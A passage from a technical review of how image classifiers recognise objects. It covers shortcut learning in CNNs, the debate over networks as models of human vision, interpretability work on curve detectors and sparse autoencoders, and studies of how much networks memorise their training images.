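Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, tested whether CNNs would rely on shape rather than on a signal that, unlike a background, tells people nothing about what to expect. They enlarged the photographs in CIFAR-10 to 224 by 224 pixels and added a signal that predicted the category. In one version, the signal was a scattering of black and white pixels whose density varied slightly between categories. In the most extreme version, it was a single pixel, out of 50,176, whose position and colour depended on the category.

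They took two CNNs already trained to classify ImageNet and trained them further on the altered images. Both networks were almost perfect on new images with the same signals. When the signal was missing, accuracy fell to near chance, although one network did somewhat better than the other in the single-pixel version. When an image carried the scattered pixels or the single pixel of another category, accuracy was at or below chance, because the networks tended to classify images by the signal instead of the object.

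Malhotra and colleagues note that CNNs may still encode shape, but do not seem to give it more weight than other predictive features. Ordinary photographs seldom contain a signal as reliable as the added pixel. The experiment shows what a CNN learns when such a signal is available, but does not measure how much its performance on ImageNet depends on such signals.

People behave differently from networks. In a later study, *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught adults and CNNs to sort invented objects made of coloured patches into five categories. Each category had its own shape and a second feature, such as a segment of a certain colour. Some test images combined the shape of one category with the second feature of another.

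People generally kept using shape, even when a fifth of the training images lacked the predictive shape and the second feature was the better predictor. The CNNs often used the second feature, and relied on it more as it became more predictive. This happened even when the researchers first trained a CNN to classify mainly by shape and then froze its convolutional layers, so that only the later layers could change. The frozen layers must therefore have preserved information about the other features.

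When shape did not predict the category, people failed to learn from the local features, even after the researchers told them what type of feature to look for. But some people used colour instead of shape when the colour of the whole object predicted the category. The study shows that people's preference is much harder to change than a CNN's, but it does not show whether that preference is innate or learned, because the adults had a lifetime of experience with objects.

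### The wider case from psychology

These experiments are part of a broader criticism. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (December 2022), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues dispute the common claim that neural networks are the best models of human object recognition. That claim rests mainly on how well networks classify photographs and predict human errors and brain activity. They object that good predictions do not show a shared mechanism, just as a digital clock can predict the time on a mechanical one without having gears. In their view, researchers should change one property of an image at a time and check whether the change affects networks and people in the same way. They conclude that networks explain almost none of the findings from such experiments.

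Their critics accepted many of the findings but not the pessimism. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, agree that networks rely on local features more than people do. But they call any such difference a "snapshot in time", and note that some newer networks prefer shape about as strongly as people do. They also find it unsurprising that networks trained to label still photographs fail at other visual tasks, and add that for many of those tasks no rival model works on actual images either. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, similarly complain that those who criticise networks offer no alternative, and recommend adding more comparisons with people to shared benchmarks. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, argue that one network's failure is evidence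 against that network and helps researchers build a better one.

The critics and their opponents partly agree. In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues agree that neural networks will play an important role in modelling vision, and the dispute is partly about how to test them. In their review, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), two of the critics' opponents, call networks promising but not yet adequate as models of human object recognition.

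The debate has limited bearing on whether image classifiers generalise, because a network could classify unfamiliar images correctly using features that people ignore. Generalisation depends on whether the features a network uses still work when backgrounds, textures and styles change.

### Whether networks use the arrangement of parts

BagNet shows that small patches are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, but another network might classify the same photographs by other means. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, tested this by scrambling features inside a network. Scrambling the image itself would also damage the parts and create artificial edges.

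They first trained a CNN whose units, like BagNet's, each depended on only a small patch of the image, and froze it. They then passed its features to a second CNN that could combine them across the whole image. If networks only add up local evidence, the second CNN should improve accuracy very little, and it should not matter whether the features keep their original positions.

Adding the second CNN raised accuracy considerably on human-drawn sketches, which have outlines but no texture. The gain was smaller when the researchers scrambled the positions of features from the smallest patches throughout training. On ImageNet and a set of animal photographs, the second CNN helped only a little, and it did not help at all when the features were scrambled. When the researchers trained the system normally and scrambled the features only during testing, accuracy fell sharply on sketches but much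 less on animals. Swapping only neighbouring features did much less harm, so the drop came mainly from losing the overall arrangement.

The effect of scrambling also varied widely within ImageNet. It made little difference to the recognition of zebras, brain coral and fields of rapeseed, all of which have distinctive surfaces. It impaired recognition of water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts much more. A network can apparently recognise one category by its texture and another by how its parts fit together.

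This is good evidence that CNNs can learn spatial relations and that categories should not all be treated alike. It is weaker evidence that CNNs recognise whole objects, because even on sketches, patches larger than 47 by 47 pixels (about 4% of the image) improved accuracy only slightly. Farahat and colleagues conclude that the most useful features are intermediate in size, larger than a bit of fur but smaller than a complete outline.

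Bersch and colleagues found signs of a different problem in ViTs, which sometimes fail to use the evidence of an object in their patch embeddings. They applied the final category weights to each patch's embedding to see which category scored highest. In some of the errors on pasted images, the correct category scored highest for many patches, but another scored highest for the classification token, which determines the answer. In one ViT, the correct category was among the top five in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes swapped the top two categories, based partly on how tightly the patches supporting each were clustered, raised overall accuracy by 5.7 points on the images used to choose the rule.

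Most of the accuracy lost as the backgrounds became more foreign came not from these cases but from images where few patches favoured the object. Unlike in BagNet, the patches also do not provide independent evidence, because self-attention has already mixed information from the whole image into each one.

### What the view predicts

If a network mainly adds up local evidence, moving the parts of an object around should reduce its accuracy only slightly, as long as the parts stay intact. Removing fine detail should reduce accuracy much more, even if the outline remains. The network should therefore classify silhouettes poorly, and should label a picture "elephant" when it combines the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant.

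If networks learn shortcuts, by contrast, their errors should follow accidental patterns in the training set and change when the training set does. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training a network on objects with random backgrounds. It scored 17.3 points higher on such images than a network trained on the original photographs, and only about 15% on backgrounds alone, where guessing would give 11%. A network should likewise learn shape when nothing easier predicts the label, as with sketches, so networks that use shape after such training are not evidence against the view. It would be harder for the view to explain a network that relied mainly on shape after training on ordinary photographs, where texture and background are often enough to predict the label.

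Unlike the strong template view, this view predicts that broad patterns in the training set matter more than the few photographs most similar to a new picture. For example, adding many beach pictures that show other animals but no cows should make a network worse at recognising a cow on a beach, because sand and water would then count as evidence for those animals.

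## The view that networks learn reusable parts and objects

The evidence for the parts-and-objects view comes mainly from examining what happens inside a network. Finding a unit that responds to wheels is fairly easy. Showing how the network computes that response takes more work, and showing that the label it gives an image depends on that response takes even more.

### Projecting activity back to pixels

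We can display a filter from a CNN's first layer as a small picture because its weights apply directly to pixels. The weights in deeper layers apply to the outputs of other filters, so they can't be displayed this way. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) instead traced responses in a network much like AlexNet back to the pixels. They gave the network a photograph, picked one response in one layer and set the layer's other responses to zero. They then worked back through the layers one at a time. Max-pooling discards the position of each response it keeps, so they recorded those positions while the network processed the photograph and used them to put the responses back. They then set negative values to zero and applied the layer's filters, flipped. This produced a fragment of the photograph in which the structures that had contributed most to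 the response stood out.

They repeated this for a random sample of filters, using the nine images that activated each one most strongly. Filters in the second layer responded to corners and to edges between colours, and those in the third layer responded to textures such as mesh and to printed text. The fourth layer had filters for dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had filters for whole keyboards and dogs in varied poses. But one filter in the fifth layer, the deepest of these, responded to the grass behind the objects rather than to the objects themselves.

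Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across each image and recorded the network's output at every position to find which parts of the image the label depended on. Covering a Pomeranian's face sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian", and if the dog's ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the label depended most on the wheel. The most active feature may therefore not be the one that most affects the label.

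They also checked whether the network represents the same part similarly in different dogs. They hid the left eye, the right eye or the nose in photographs of five dogs and noted which of the fifth layer's responses rose and which fell. The changes varied less from dog to dog when they hid one of these parts (scores of 0.07 to 0.08) than when they hid random regions (0.11). The difference nearly disappeared two layers later, and five dogs is a small sample.

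### Testing a curve detector

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made a more detailed case in *Zoom In*, using InceptionV1, the CNN also known as GoogLeNet. They proposed that networks consist of understandable features joined by weights into "circuits" that researchers can study like small machines. They began with curve detectors because these lie between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepts, and detectors for ears or faces, which many researchers doubt.

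Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, examined ten units in one of the network's early layers that each seemed to respond to curves facing a different way. They first used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels to make a unit respond as strongly as possible. This resembles training, but changes the image instead of the weights. It produced curves every time, even when they rewarded it for producing varied images.

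Such images are extreme, and a unit could behave differently on ordinary ones. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one unit showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. Without seeing the unit's responses, Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 image samples by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. The groups matched different levels of response, with clear curves producing the strongest. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total output. Some of the rest came from faint curves that he had missed, and some may have been mistaken responses.

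Cammarata and colleagues then drew their own stimuli. Simple drawn curves produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above a unit's average. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, which grew stronger as the corners became rounder. Colour and brightness made little difference. When they rotated photographs of curves, each unit's response faded as the next unit's grew. One weakness was that barely visible changes in a drawn curve's orientation or curvature could shift a response by several standard deviations.

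### Rebuilding the detector by hand

The weights show how the network computes these responses. The curve detectors take much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Each simple detector connects to a later one through a 5-by-5 grid of weights. When the two face the same way, the positive weights form an arc, so the later detector responds when short curves line up along a longer one. Simple detectors facing the opposite way have negative weights, so they reduce the later detector's response.

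Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, used this account to set the roughly 50,000 weights of a small network by hand. Its curve detectors responded much like the learned ones to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations, but handled varied colours and textures less well.

This is stronger evidence than a picture of what excites a unit, because many different mechanisms could respond strongly to the same image. To build a replacement, researchers have to specify every step, and the result predicts a response to every new image. If they had misunderstood an important step, the two sets of responses would probably have differed. The match still does not prove that the two networks work identically or show how much InceptionV1 relies on curves when it labels a photograph.

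### Parts in particular positions

Olah and colleagues found a unit in a later layer that detects cars by combining wheels and windows. Its weights favour windows in the upper part of the region it covers and wheels in the lower part. Suppose such a unit gives windows a weight of 1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and wheels the reverse. A car with its windows above its wheels scores 2, and one with the two swapped scores −2, which a ReLU sets to 0. A classifier that only counted parts, as BagNet in effect does, would give both the same score.

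The network's dog-head detectors are more elaborate. InceptionV1 has separate series of units for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each series suppresses the other. A later unit combines them to respond to heads facing either way. Units for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. Olah and colleagues point out that the network could have relied on a jumble of eyes, fur and snout, so it is surprising that training produced something more orderly.

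### Reuse within and between networks

A feature is reusable if it serves several purposes. InceptionV1's curve detectors feed into units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, a VGG network and a ResNet, but called this evidence anecdotal. They warned that two networks can have closely correlated units that detect different things, such as fur in one and a dog's body in the other.

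The conference abstract *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that the circuits for different categories shared anywhere from less than 1% to more than 99% of their parts. A network therefore does not build every object from a single set of parts.

A practical test of reuse is to give a network new categories. Zeiler and Fergus kept all but the last layer of their ImageNet network fixed and trained a new last layer on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories. Beforehand, they had retrained the network without the few images that appeared in both datasets. With 60 labelled images per category, this network was 74.2% accurate, while the same design trained only on Caltech-256 reached 38.8%. With only six images per category, the ImageNet features beat the best earlier method, which had reached 55.2% with 60.

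Most of this advantage came from the deeper layers. A simple classifier was 24.6% accurate when it used features from the first layer, 46.0% with the third and 71.7% with the seventh. The network had evidently learned features useful beyond the categories it was trained on. But these features could include textures as well as parts, and the photographs in Caltech-256 resemble those in ImageNet. On PASCAL, a set of fuller scenes, the same features scored 3.2 percentage points below the best competing method. Good features can also make a nearest-neighbour classifier work well, so a network whose features transfer well may still be comparing images with stored examples.

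### Units with several meanings

Many units respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation of this unit shows whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bodies, not a feature common to all three. Olah and colleagues also found that the layer after the car detector has no unit that responds only to cars. The network spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs.

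They call this superposition, and think that it lets a network represent more features than it has units. Suppose a layer with two units represents a cat as (1, 0), a car as (−0.5, 0.87) and a cup as (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of the layer's output with each direction identifies the object, even though neither unit stands for a single object. A car scores about 1 for "car" and −0.5 for the other two. The scheme works as long as the objects rarely appear together, since all three at once add up to (0, 0).

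A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover such directions. In a common version, it computes

z = TopK(W(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is an embedding, and W, D and b are learned weights. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The list z is much longer than x, but nearly all of it is zero, so the autoencoder has to rebuild x from a few columns of D. Each column is a direction in the embedding space, which researchers call a feature or a concept. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used the method on the network that Olah and colleagues had studied. It identified curve detectors that the earlier work had missed and separated some units with several meanings into simpler features.

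### Concepts in current vision transformers

Researchers have since applied sparse autoencoders to much larger networks. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, a ViT trained on unlabelled images. They described each patch's 768-number embedding using at most about eight of 32,000 concepts, which captured more than 88% of the variation in the embeddings. They then trained simple classifiers on the embeddings and calculated how much each concept contributed to the results.

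The classifiers used different concepts for different tasks. To outline objects, they used concepts that respond along edges and contours. To estimate depth, they used perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine detail. To name objects, they used a wider range of concepts, including objects and their parts.

But for categories such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts was usually what Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" concept. This concept is active on patches all around the animal but not on the animal itself, and it disappears when the researchers hide the animal. A map of where it is active would wrongly suggest that the network relies on the background. The concept depends on the object but is not a part in the ordinary sense, and Biederman's theory includes nothing like it.

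Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, examined features from every layer of DINOv2, CLIP and a ViT trained on labelled images, and described about 6,600 of them by hand. Early features included colours and lines, and later ones included parts and objects, much as in CNNs. One early feature in the ViT responded to an L-shaped corner only if it fell within a single patch, while a later one responded to the foreheads of many different animals. They also found a series of features in the ViT that builds lines from colour contrasts and curves from lines. This resembles the circuit in InceptionV1, although a ViT has no built-in filters that slide across the image.

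### Changing a feature and measuring the output

Kim and colleagues also traced which features led to a label. For a Granny Smith apple, the ViT's early layers had features for green, its middle layers added features for round shapes and round fruit, and a later feature responded only to Granny Smiths. For a freight car, the most important features were a container, a wheel and graffiti. The container and wheel are parts of the object, but graffiti is a shortcut the network learned because many freight cars in ImageNet have it.

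To test this account, the researchers replaced the activity of the graffiti feature with its median value across the dataset. They did the same for misleading features in six other categories, choosing each feature by examining a single image. They then measured how well the network's scores separated images of the real category from images that contained only the misleading feature, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%.

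This experiment shows that the features affected the label and were not merely present. It also shows that one feature can work the same way across many images, since the researchers found each feature using only one image. It is less direct evidence about parts, because they removed shortcuts rather than object parts such as wheels. Their method also leaves out the details of self-attention, so it does not show how a ViT combines distant parts into a whole shape.

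### How much of a network fits this account

Critics can object that curve and car detectors are hand-picked examples. Olah and colleagues replied that, after thousands of hours of studying units, they believe most are understandable, but this is a judgement rather than a count. A results page from MIT CSAIL gives a count for one layer of a CNN. It compares the regions where each unit is active with regions that people have labelled as objects, textures and other concepts. Of the layer's 384 units, 110 matched one of 40 concepts, although a match required an overlap of only 4% of the combined area.

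Sparse autoencoders improve on individual units, but researchers disagree about how much. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate features and units without telling them which were which, and the features were easier to interpret in every layer. In a stricter test, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gave a language model descriptions of image regions, along with a feature's response to each, and had it guess what the feature detected. The model then used its guess to predict the feature's responses to other images, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

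They tried 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and image collection. The reconstructions all captured 89% to 99% of the variation in the embeddings, but the average scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Other common measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with this one or with each other. Part of the problem may be the written descriptions, which leave out visual detail. Still, an autoencoder can evidently reproduce a network's activity accurately without dividing it into features that people can describe.

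A feature that people can describe may also have little effect on the label, like the text on Zeiler and Fergus's car. Finding shape or part detectors therefore does not refute the local-feature view.

### Better classifiers, worse models of primate vision

Even a network that learns reusable features may not learn the ones that people use. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared networks with recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. For each network, they fitted a weighted sum of its units to the neurons' responses to some images and used it to predict the responses to others. Among the best-fitting networks, predictions improved as accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, where the predictions explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses.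 Above 70%, more accurate networks made worse predictions.

The same pattern appeared when Linsley and colleagues compared a second set of neural recordings with hundreds of CNNs, ViTs and hybrids. Of these networks, 111 were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of the four, released in 2023, predicted the neurons' activity no better than a small network from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the regions they found useful for recognising objects, and compared these with the pixels each network was most sensitive to. A ResNet trained on images altered to fool it matched people best, and more accurate networks matched people less well. Linsley and colleagues think that these networks use other information, such as background textures. When they trained networks to attend to the regions people had marked, the fit to the monkey recordings improved,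 so the gap is not inherent to neural networks.

These findings count against the idea that greater accuracy alone will lead networks to see as primates do. They are weaker evidence about whether networks learn parts, because a network could detect wheels reliably and also use many features that no monkey uses.

### What the view predicts

If a network reuses parts, removing its wheel feature should lower its scores for bicycles, trucks and freight cars but hardly affect those for cats. Moving the wheels to the roof of a car should also lower the score for "car", even if every wheel remains intact. On the local-feature view, the move should lower the score much less.

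The network should also recognise familiar parts with unfamiliar surfaces or in new combinations, such as a wicker bicycle or a chair design that was not in its training set. Deleting the few training photographs most similar to the new picture should make little difference. If the network has also learned shortcuts, such as using graffiti to identify freight cars, it should recognise a clean freight car with less confidence, and it may give a graffiti-covered wall some score for "freight car".

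## How much recognition depends on remembered training images

If the strong template view is right, removing certain photographs from a network's training set should make it fail on certain new pictures. Researchers have tested this prediction by training thousands of networks on slightly different sets of images.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary networks have ample capacity to memorise individual images. They replaced every training label with a random one, so one photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck" and another "ship". No feature of frogs predicts such labels, so a network can get them all right only by telling each image apart from the others.

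A small version of the CNN Inception learned all the random labels assigned to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. A larger version learned 95.20% of the random labels assigned to ImageNet images, and about 90% even with standard techniques meant to discourage memorisation. Training took only slightly longer than with real labels. The networks also learned labels for images of random noise.

On new CIFAR-10 images, the network trained on random labels was 9.78% accurate, which is no better than guessing. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same design on real labels with the same settings, it again fitted every training image, but was 85.75% accurate on new ones. Both networks had the same number of weights and perfect training accuracy, so neither property explains why only one generalised. The experiment shows how much a network can memorise, but not whether it relies on memory when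 the labels follow a pattern. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly argues that we cannot explain good generalisation by supposing that networks are too simple to memorise their training data.

Even a network trained on random labels does more than memorise them. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that the weights also adapt to the main ways the images vary, which can help when the network later learns real labels for other images.

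### Common patterns come first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a simple network 100 times from different starting weights, stopping each time after one pass through the data. The network classified some real images correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time. When random noise replaced the images, the differences between them were no larger than chance would produce. If the network memorised images one by one, they should all be about equally hard to learn, so the easy images probably fitted patterns that many images shared.

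Arpit and colleagues also gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images. Accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network learned the wrong labels. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, made random labels much harder to learn but had little effect on accuracy with real ones.

These results suggest that networks learn common patterns first and exceptions later. But engineers often keep training until a network fits nearly every training image, so the finished network may have learned both.

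### Scores for memorisation and influence

To find out which images a network has memorised, we need to know what it would have done without them. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined a score for this:

mem(i) = P(correct on image i, trained with i) − P(correct on image i, trained without i)

The probabilities are over the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. A matching score measures the influence of training image i on test image j:

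infl(i, j) = P(correct on image j, trained with i) − P(correct on image j, trained without i)

Suppose we train 200 networks, but include a certain photograph of a bobsled from above in the training data of only 100. If 98 of those 100 networks label it correctly, but only 28 of the others do, its memorisation score is 0.98 − 0.28 = 0.70. An ordinary side view might score 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02, because networks label it correctly almost as often without training on it. If a test photograph shows another bobsled from above, and 75 of the networks trained on the first photograph label it correctly, compared with 50 of the others, the first photograph's influence on it is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. A high score means that the networks' answers depend on having trained on the photograph, but their weights need not contain a copy of it.

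Removing each image in turn and retraining many times would take millions of runs, even for a set of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 2,000 ResNets on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images. Any given image was in the training sets of about 1,400 networks and absent from those of about 600, so they could use the same 2,000 networks to calculate a score for every image.

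About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. The high-scoring images were unusual views, ambiguous pictures and mislabelled images. Each network was trained on only part of ImageNet and so had fewer similar images to learn from, which may have raised the scores somewhat.

Feldman and Zhang then trained networks without the memorised 32%. Accuracy on test images fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when they removed the same number of images at random. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, probably because many of the random ones were easy and redundant. Still, the networks trained without these roughly 400,000 images kept most of their accuracy.

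### Pairs of training and test images

Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same category in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence score of at least 0.15 on the test image. ImageNet contained 1,641 such pairs, involving 2.92% of its test images. Most of these test images depended strongly on only one training image. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, 8.88% of the test images belonged to such pairs.

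To check that these effects were real, they retrained networks on CIFAR-100 without the training images in the pairs. Accuracy on the paired test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the 2.5-point drop in overall accuracy. For these test images, the network depends on particular training images that researchers can identify, as the strong template view predicts.

The 2.92% figure for ImageNet probably underestimates how many test images depend on memory, because similar training images can substitute for one another. If five training photographs show the same unusual teapot, removing one may change very little, even if the network would fail if all five were removed.

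### Why rare cases need memorising

The most accurate networks memorise many mislabelled photographs, although this seems useless. Feldman's explanation is that a network cannot distinguish useless exceptions from useful ones when it has only one example of each, so it does best by learning both. A category such as "bird" contains many kinds of picture, which differ in species, pose and lighting. A few kinds are common, but a "long tail" of others is so rare that each may appear only once in the training set. One of these photographs could be an oddity that will never recur, while another could represent a kind that makes up one in a million of all pictures and will therefore turn up again among new ones.

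Feldman proved a version of this for a simplified model:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ · (expected number of once-seen examples that the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a kind of picture that appears exactly once in the training set. If such kinds are often common enough to recur, τ is large and ignoring them raises the error considerably. In one example, there are 50,000 kinds of picture, the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and the training set has 50,000 pictures. About 17% of those pictures are then the only ones of their kind in the set. A learner that failed to fit them would have an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible.

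The argument assumes that a learner cannot reliably classify a rare kind of picture until it has seen an example. On the parts-and-objects view, however, a network with a good wheel detector might recognise a wicker bicycle without having seen one, so it would not need to memorise it. The high scores in ImageNet therefore suggest that the features networks learn from common images often do not cover the rare ones, although mislabelled images would score highly however good the features were. Memory and reusable features may also work together. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a network can combine rare features that it has memorised separately.

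### Memorisation in current models

Vision transformers (ViTs) memorise individual images too. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a ViT on ImageNet with the real labels and also gave each training image one of 100,000 random labels. An extra layer learned to predict the random label from the ViT's embedding, without affecting the rest of the network. By the end of training, it was right for about 70% of the images. The extra layer failed when the ViT had random weights, so the ViT must have learned to make individual images identifiable. Accuracy was almost 0% for an extra layer attached after the ViT's first layer, and rose for those attached deeper.

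This measures something different from Feldman's score. An embedding can identify a particular photograph of a dog even if the network would have recognised the dog without training on that photograph. Becker and colleagues therefore penalised the ViT whenever the extra layer's prediction was correct. On the full ImageNet training set, this raised accuracy on test images by about 1.5 points, to 68.5%. The penalty did not help on much smaller parts of ImageNet, and it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100. On a version of ImageNet with very few images in some categories, the network could no longer recognise those categories. This fits Feldman's account, in which memory matters most where examples are scarce. But the penalty partly moved memorisation from the last layers to earlier ones, so the more accurate ViT still memorised training images.

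Feldman's score takes many training runs to compute, so researchers look for substitutes that need less computation. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) compared several in two kinds of transformer and a CNN. The best was the network's average confidence in the correct label during training.

Models trained on captioned images need a different test, because they have no fixed list of categories. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes a "déjà vu" test for CLIP. Researchers take the caption of a training image and use CLIP to find the images in a public collection that match it best. They then check whether these contain objects that were in the training image but not in its caption. A caption about a beach might retrieve images with umbrellas anyway, so they repeat the search with a second CLIP model that never saw the original pair. Any advantage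 the first model has in finding the uncaptioned objects must come from having trained on that image, and CLIP does show such an advantage. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) similarly found that, in networks trained without labels, the edge of a training image could be enough to reveal the object in it. This effect grew with network size in both CNNs and ViTs.

It is less clear whether CLIP needs this memory. According to *Captured by Captions* (2025), the déjà vu researchers found that reducing memorisation made CLIP less useful, but no such trade-off appeared with a new measure of memorisation, CLIPMem.

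### Near-duplicates in test sets

Memory helps most when a test image is nearly a copy of a training image. In Feldman and Zhang's results, influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken on the same occasion. These made up less than a fifth of the influential pairs. They result from how researchers happened to collect the data, so they do not show that memory would help with truly new pictures.

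Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for test images with copies or near-copies in the training set. They found the training image whose embedding was closest to that of each test image, then inspected the closest pairs by eye. Of the 10,000 test images in each dataset, 286 in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100 had a duplicate or very similar training image. A 110-layer ResNet misclassified none of these images in CIFAR-10, compared with 5.3% of the full test set, and 2.9% of them in CIFAR-100, compared with 26.1% of the full test set.

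They then replaced the duplicates with new images from the same source. The average error of six CNNs rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. The duplicates had therefore inflated the networks' accuracy, but most of that accuracy did not depend on them.

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) shows that ImageNet has the same problem, as some images appear, pixel for pixel, in both its training set and the set that researchers use for testing. Copies also occur across datasets. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) found copies of 229 CIFAR-100 test images in the ImageNet training set, but leaving them out lowered the accuracy of a network first trained on ImageNet by only 0.2 percentage points, from 87.7% to 87.5%. When researchers built a new ImageNet test set for *Do ImageNet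 Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they removed near-duplicates because these test memorisation more than generalisation. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia found test images in the training data of every dataset they analysed for *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025).

### Networks and nearest neighbours

A network might also compare a new image with many training images at once, in which case removing one of them would reveal little. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, tested whether networks behave as if they do this. For each image, they found the 30 training images with the most similar embeddings, took the most common label among them, and compared it with the network's prediction. In the deepest of their three networks, the two labels matched for nearly every test image by the end of training.

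Cohen and colleagues found that a network resembled a nearest-neighbour classifier less closely on new images when it had merely memorised its training set, though we might expect the opposite. When they trained a network on real labels, the difference between its category probabilities and those of the nearest-neighbour classifier followed the same course on training and test images. With random labels, the difference shrank towards zero on training images once the network had memorised them, but grew on test images. Something similar happened when they gave a network too few correctly labelled images, which made it overfit (fit its training set at the expense of new images).

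Cohen and colleagues concluded that a network that generalises learns a new way of measuring similarity and then in effect looks up the nearest training images. But its agreement with a nearest-neighbour classifier does not establish that it looks images up, because other rules can give the same answers. Suppose the embeddings of cats cluster around (1, 0) and those of dogs around (0, 1). A new image at (0.9, 0.1) is a cat according to its nearest neighbours, the nearest cluster centre or a straight line between the clusters. Cohen and colleagues also found that two classifiers that draw straight boundaries agreed closely with the deeper networks. The close agreement shows that the embedding separates the categories well, whichever rule the network then uses.

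### Separating features from memory

A more direct approach is to build a classifier that keeps the features separate from the stored examples. In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) used DINOv2, without further training, to compute embeddings of the ImageNet training images, and stored each embedding with its image's label. To classify a new image, the system finds the closest stored embeddings, and each votes for its label with weight 1/(2 + r), where r is its rank by closeness.

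This system was 83.6% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 86.3% for a trained final layer on the same embeddings. With only one stored image per category, it was about 59% accurate. Better features reduced the number of stored images needed. The largest of three DINOv2 networks did as well with about 70,000 stored images as the smallest did with 1.28 million. When Geirhos and colleagues added images from 64 new categories to the store, the system classified unseen images from those categories with about 87% accuracy, and its accuracy on ImageNet barely changed.

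The system also recognised 61.5% of a set of sketches by comparing them with stored ImageNet images, slightly more than the trained final layer did. A classifier can therefore rely entirely on stored examples and still recognise pictures that look very different from them. But DINOv2 had learned from real images, so its weights could already contain memorised information. Feldman and Zhang found signs of this in a ResNet. Just 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25 when they kept its embeddings fixed and retrained only the last layer on different subsets of CIFAR-100, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorisation must therefore have happened while the network was learning its embeddings.

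Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, removed this possibility by training a ViT only on abstract shapes and textures generated by short computer programs. Real photographs entered the system only through the store. For comparison, they trained the same design on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scene photographs. The table gives nearest-neighbour classification accuracy on ImageNet and on sets of flower and bird species.

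| Images used to train the embedding | ImageNet | Flowers | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 1.8% | 11.2% | 1.9% |
| Generated shapes and textures | 37.9% | 75.2% | 27.1% |
| Places | 47.3% | 59.5% | 19.1% |
| ImageNet | 68.9% | 83.4% | 55.2% |

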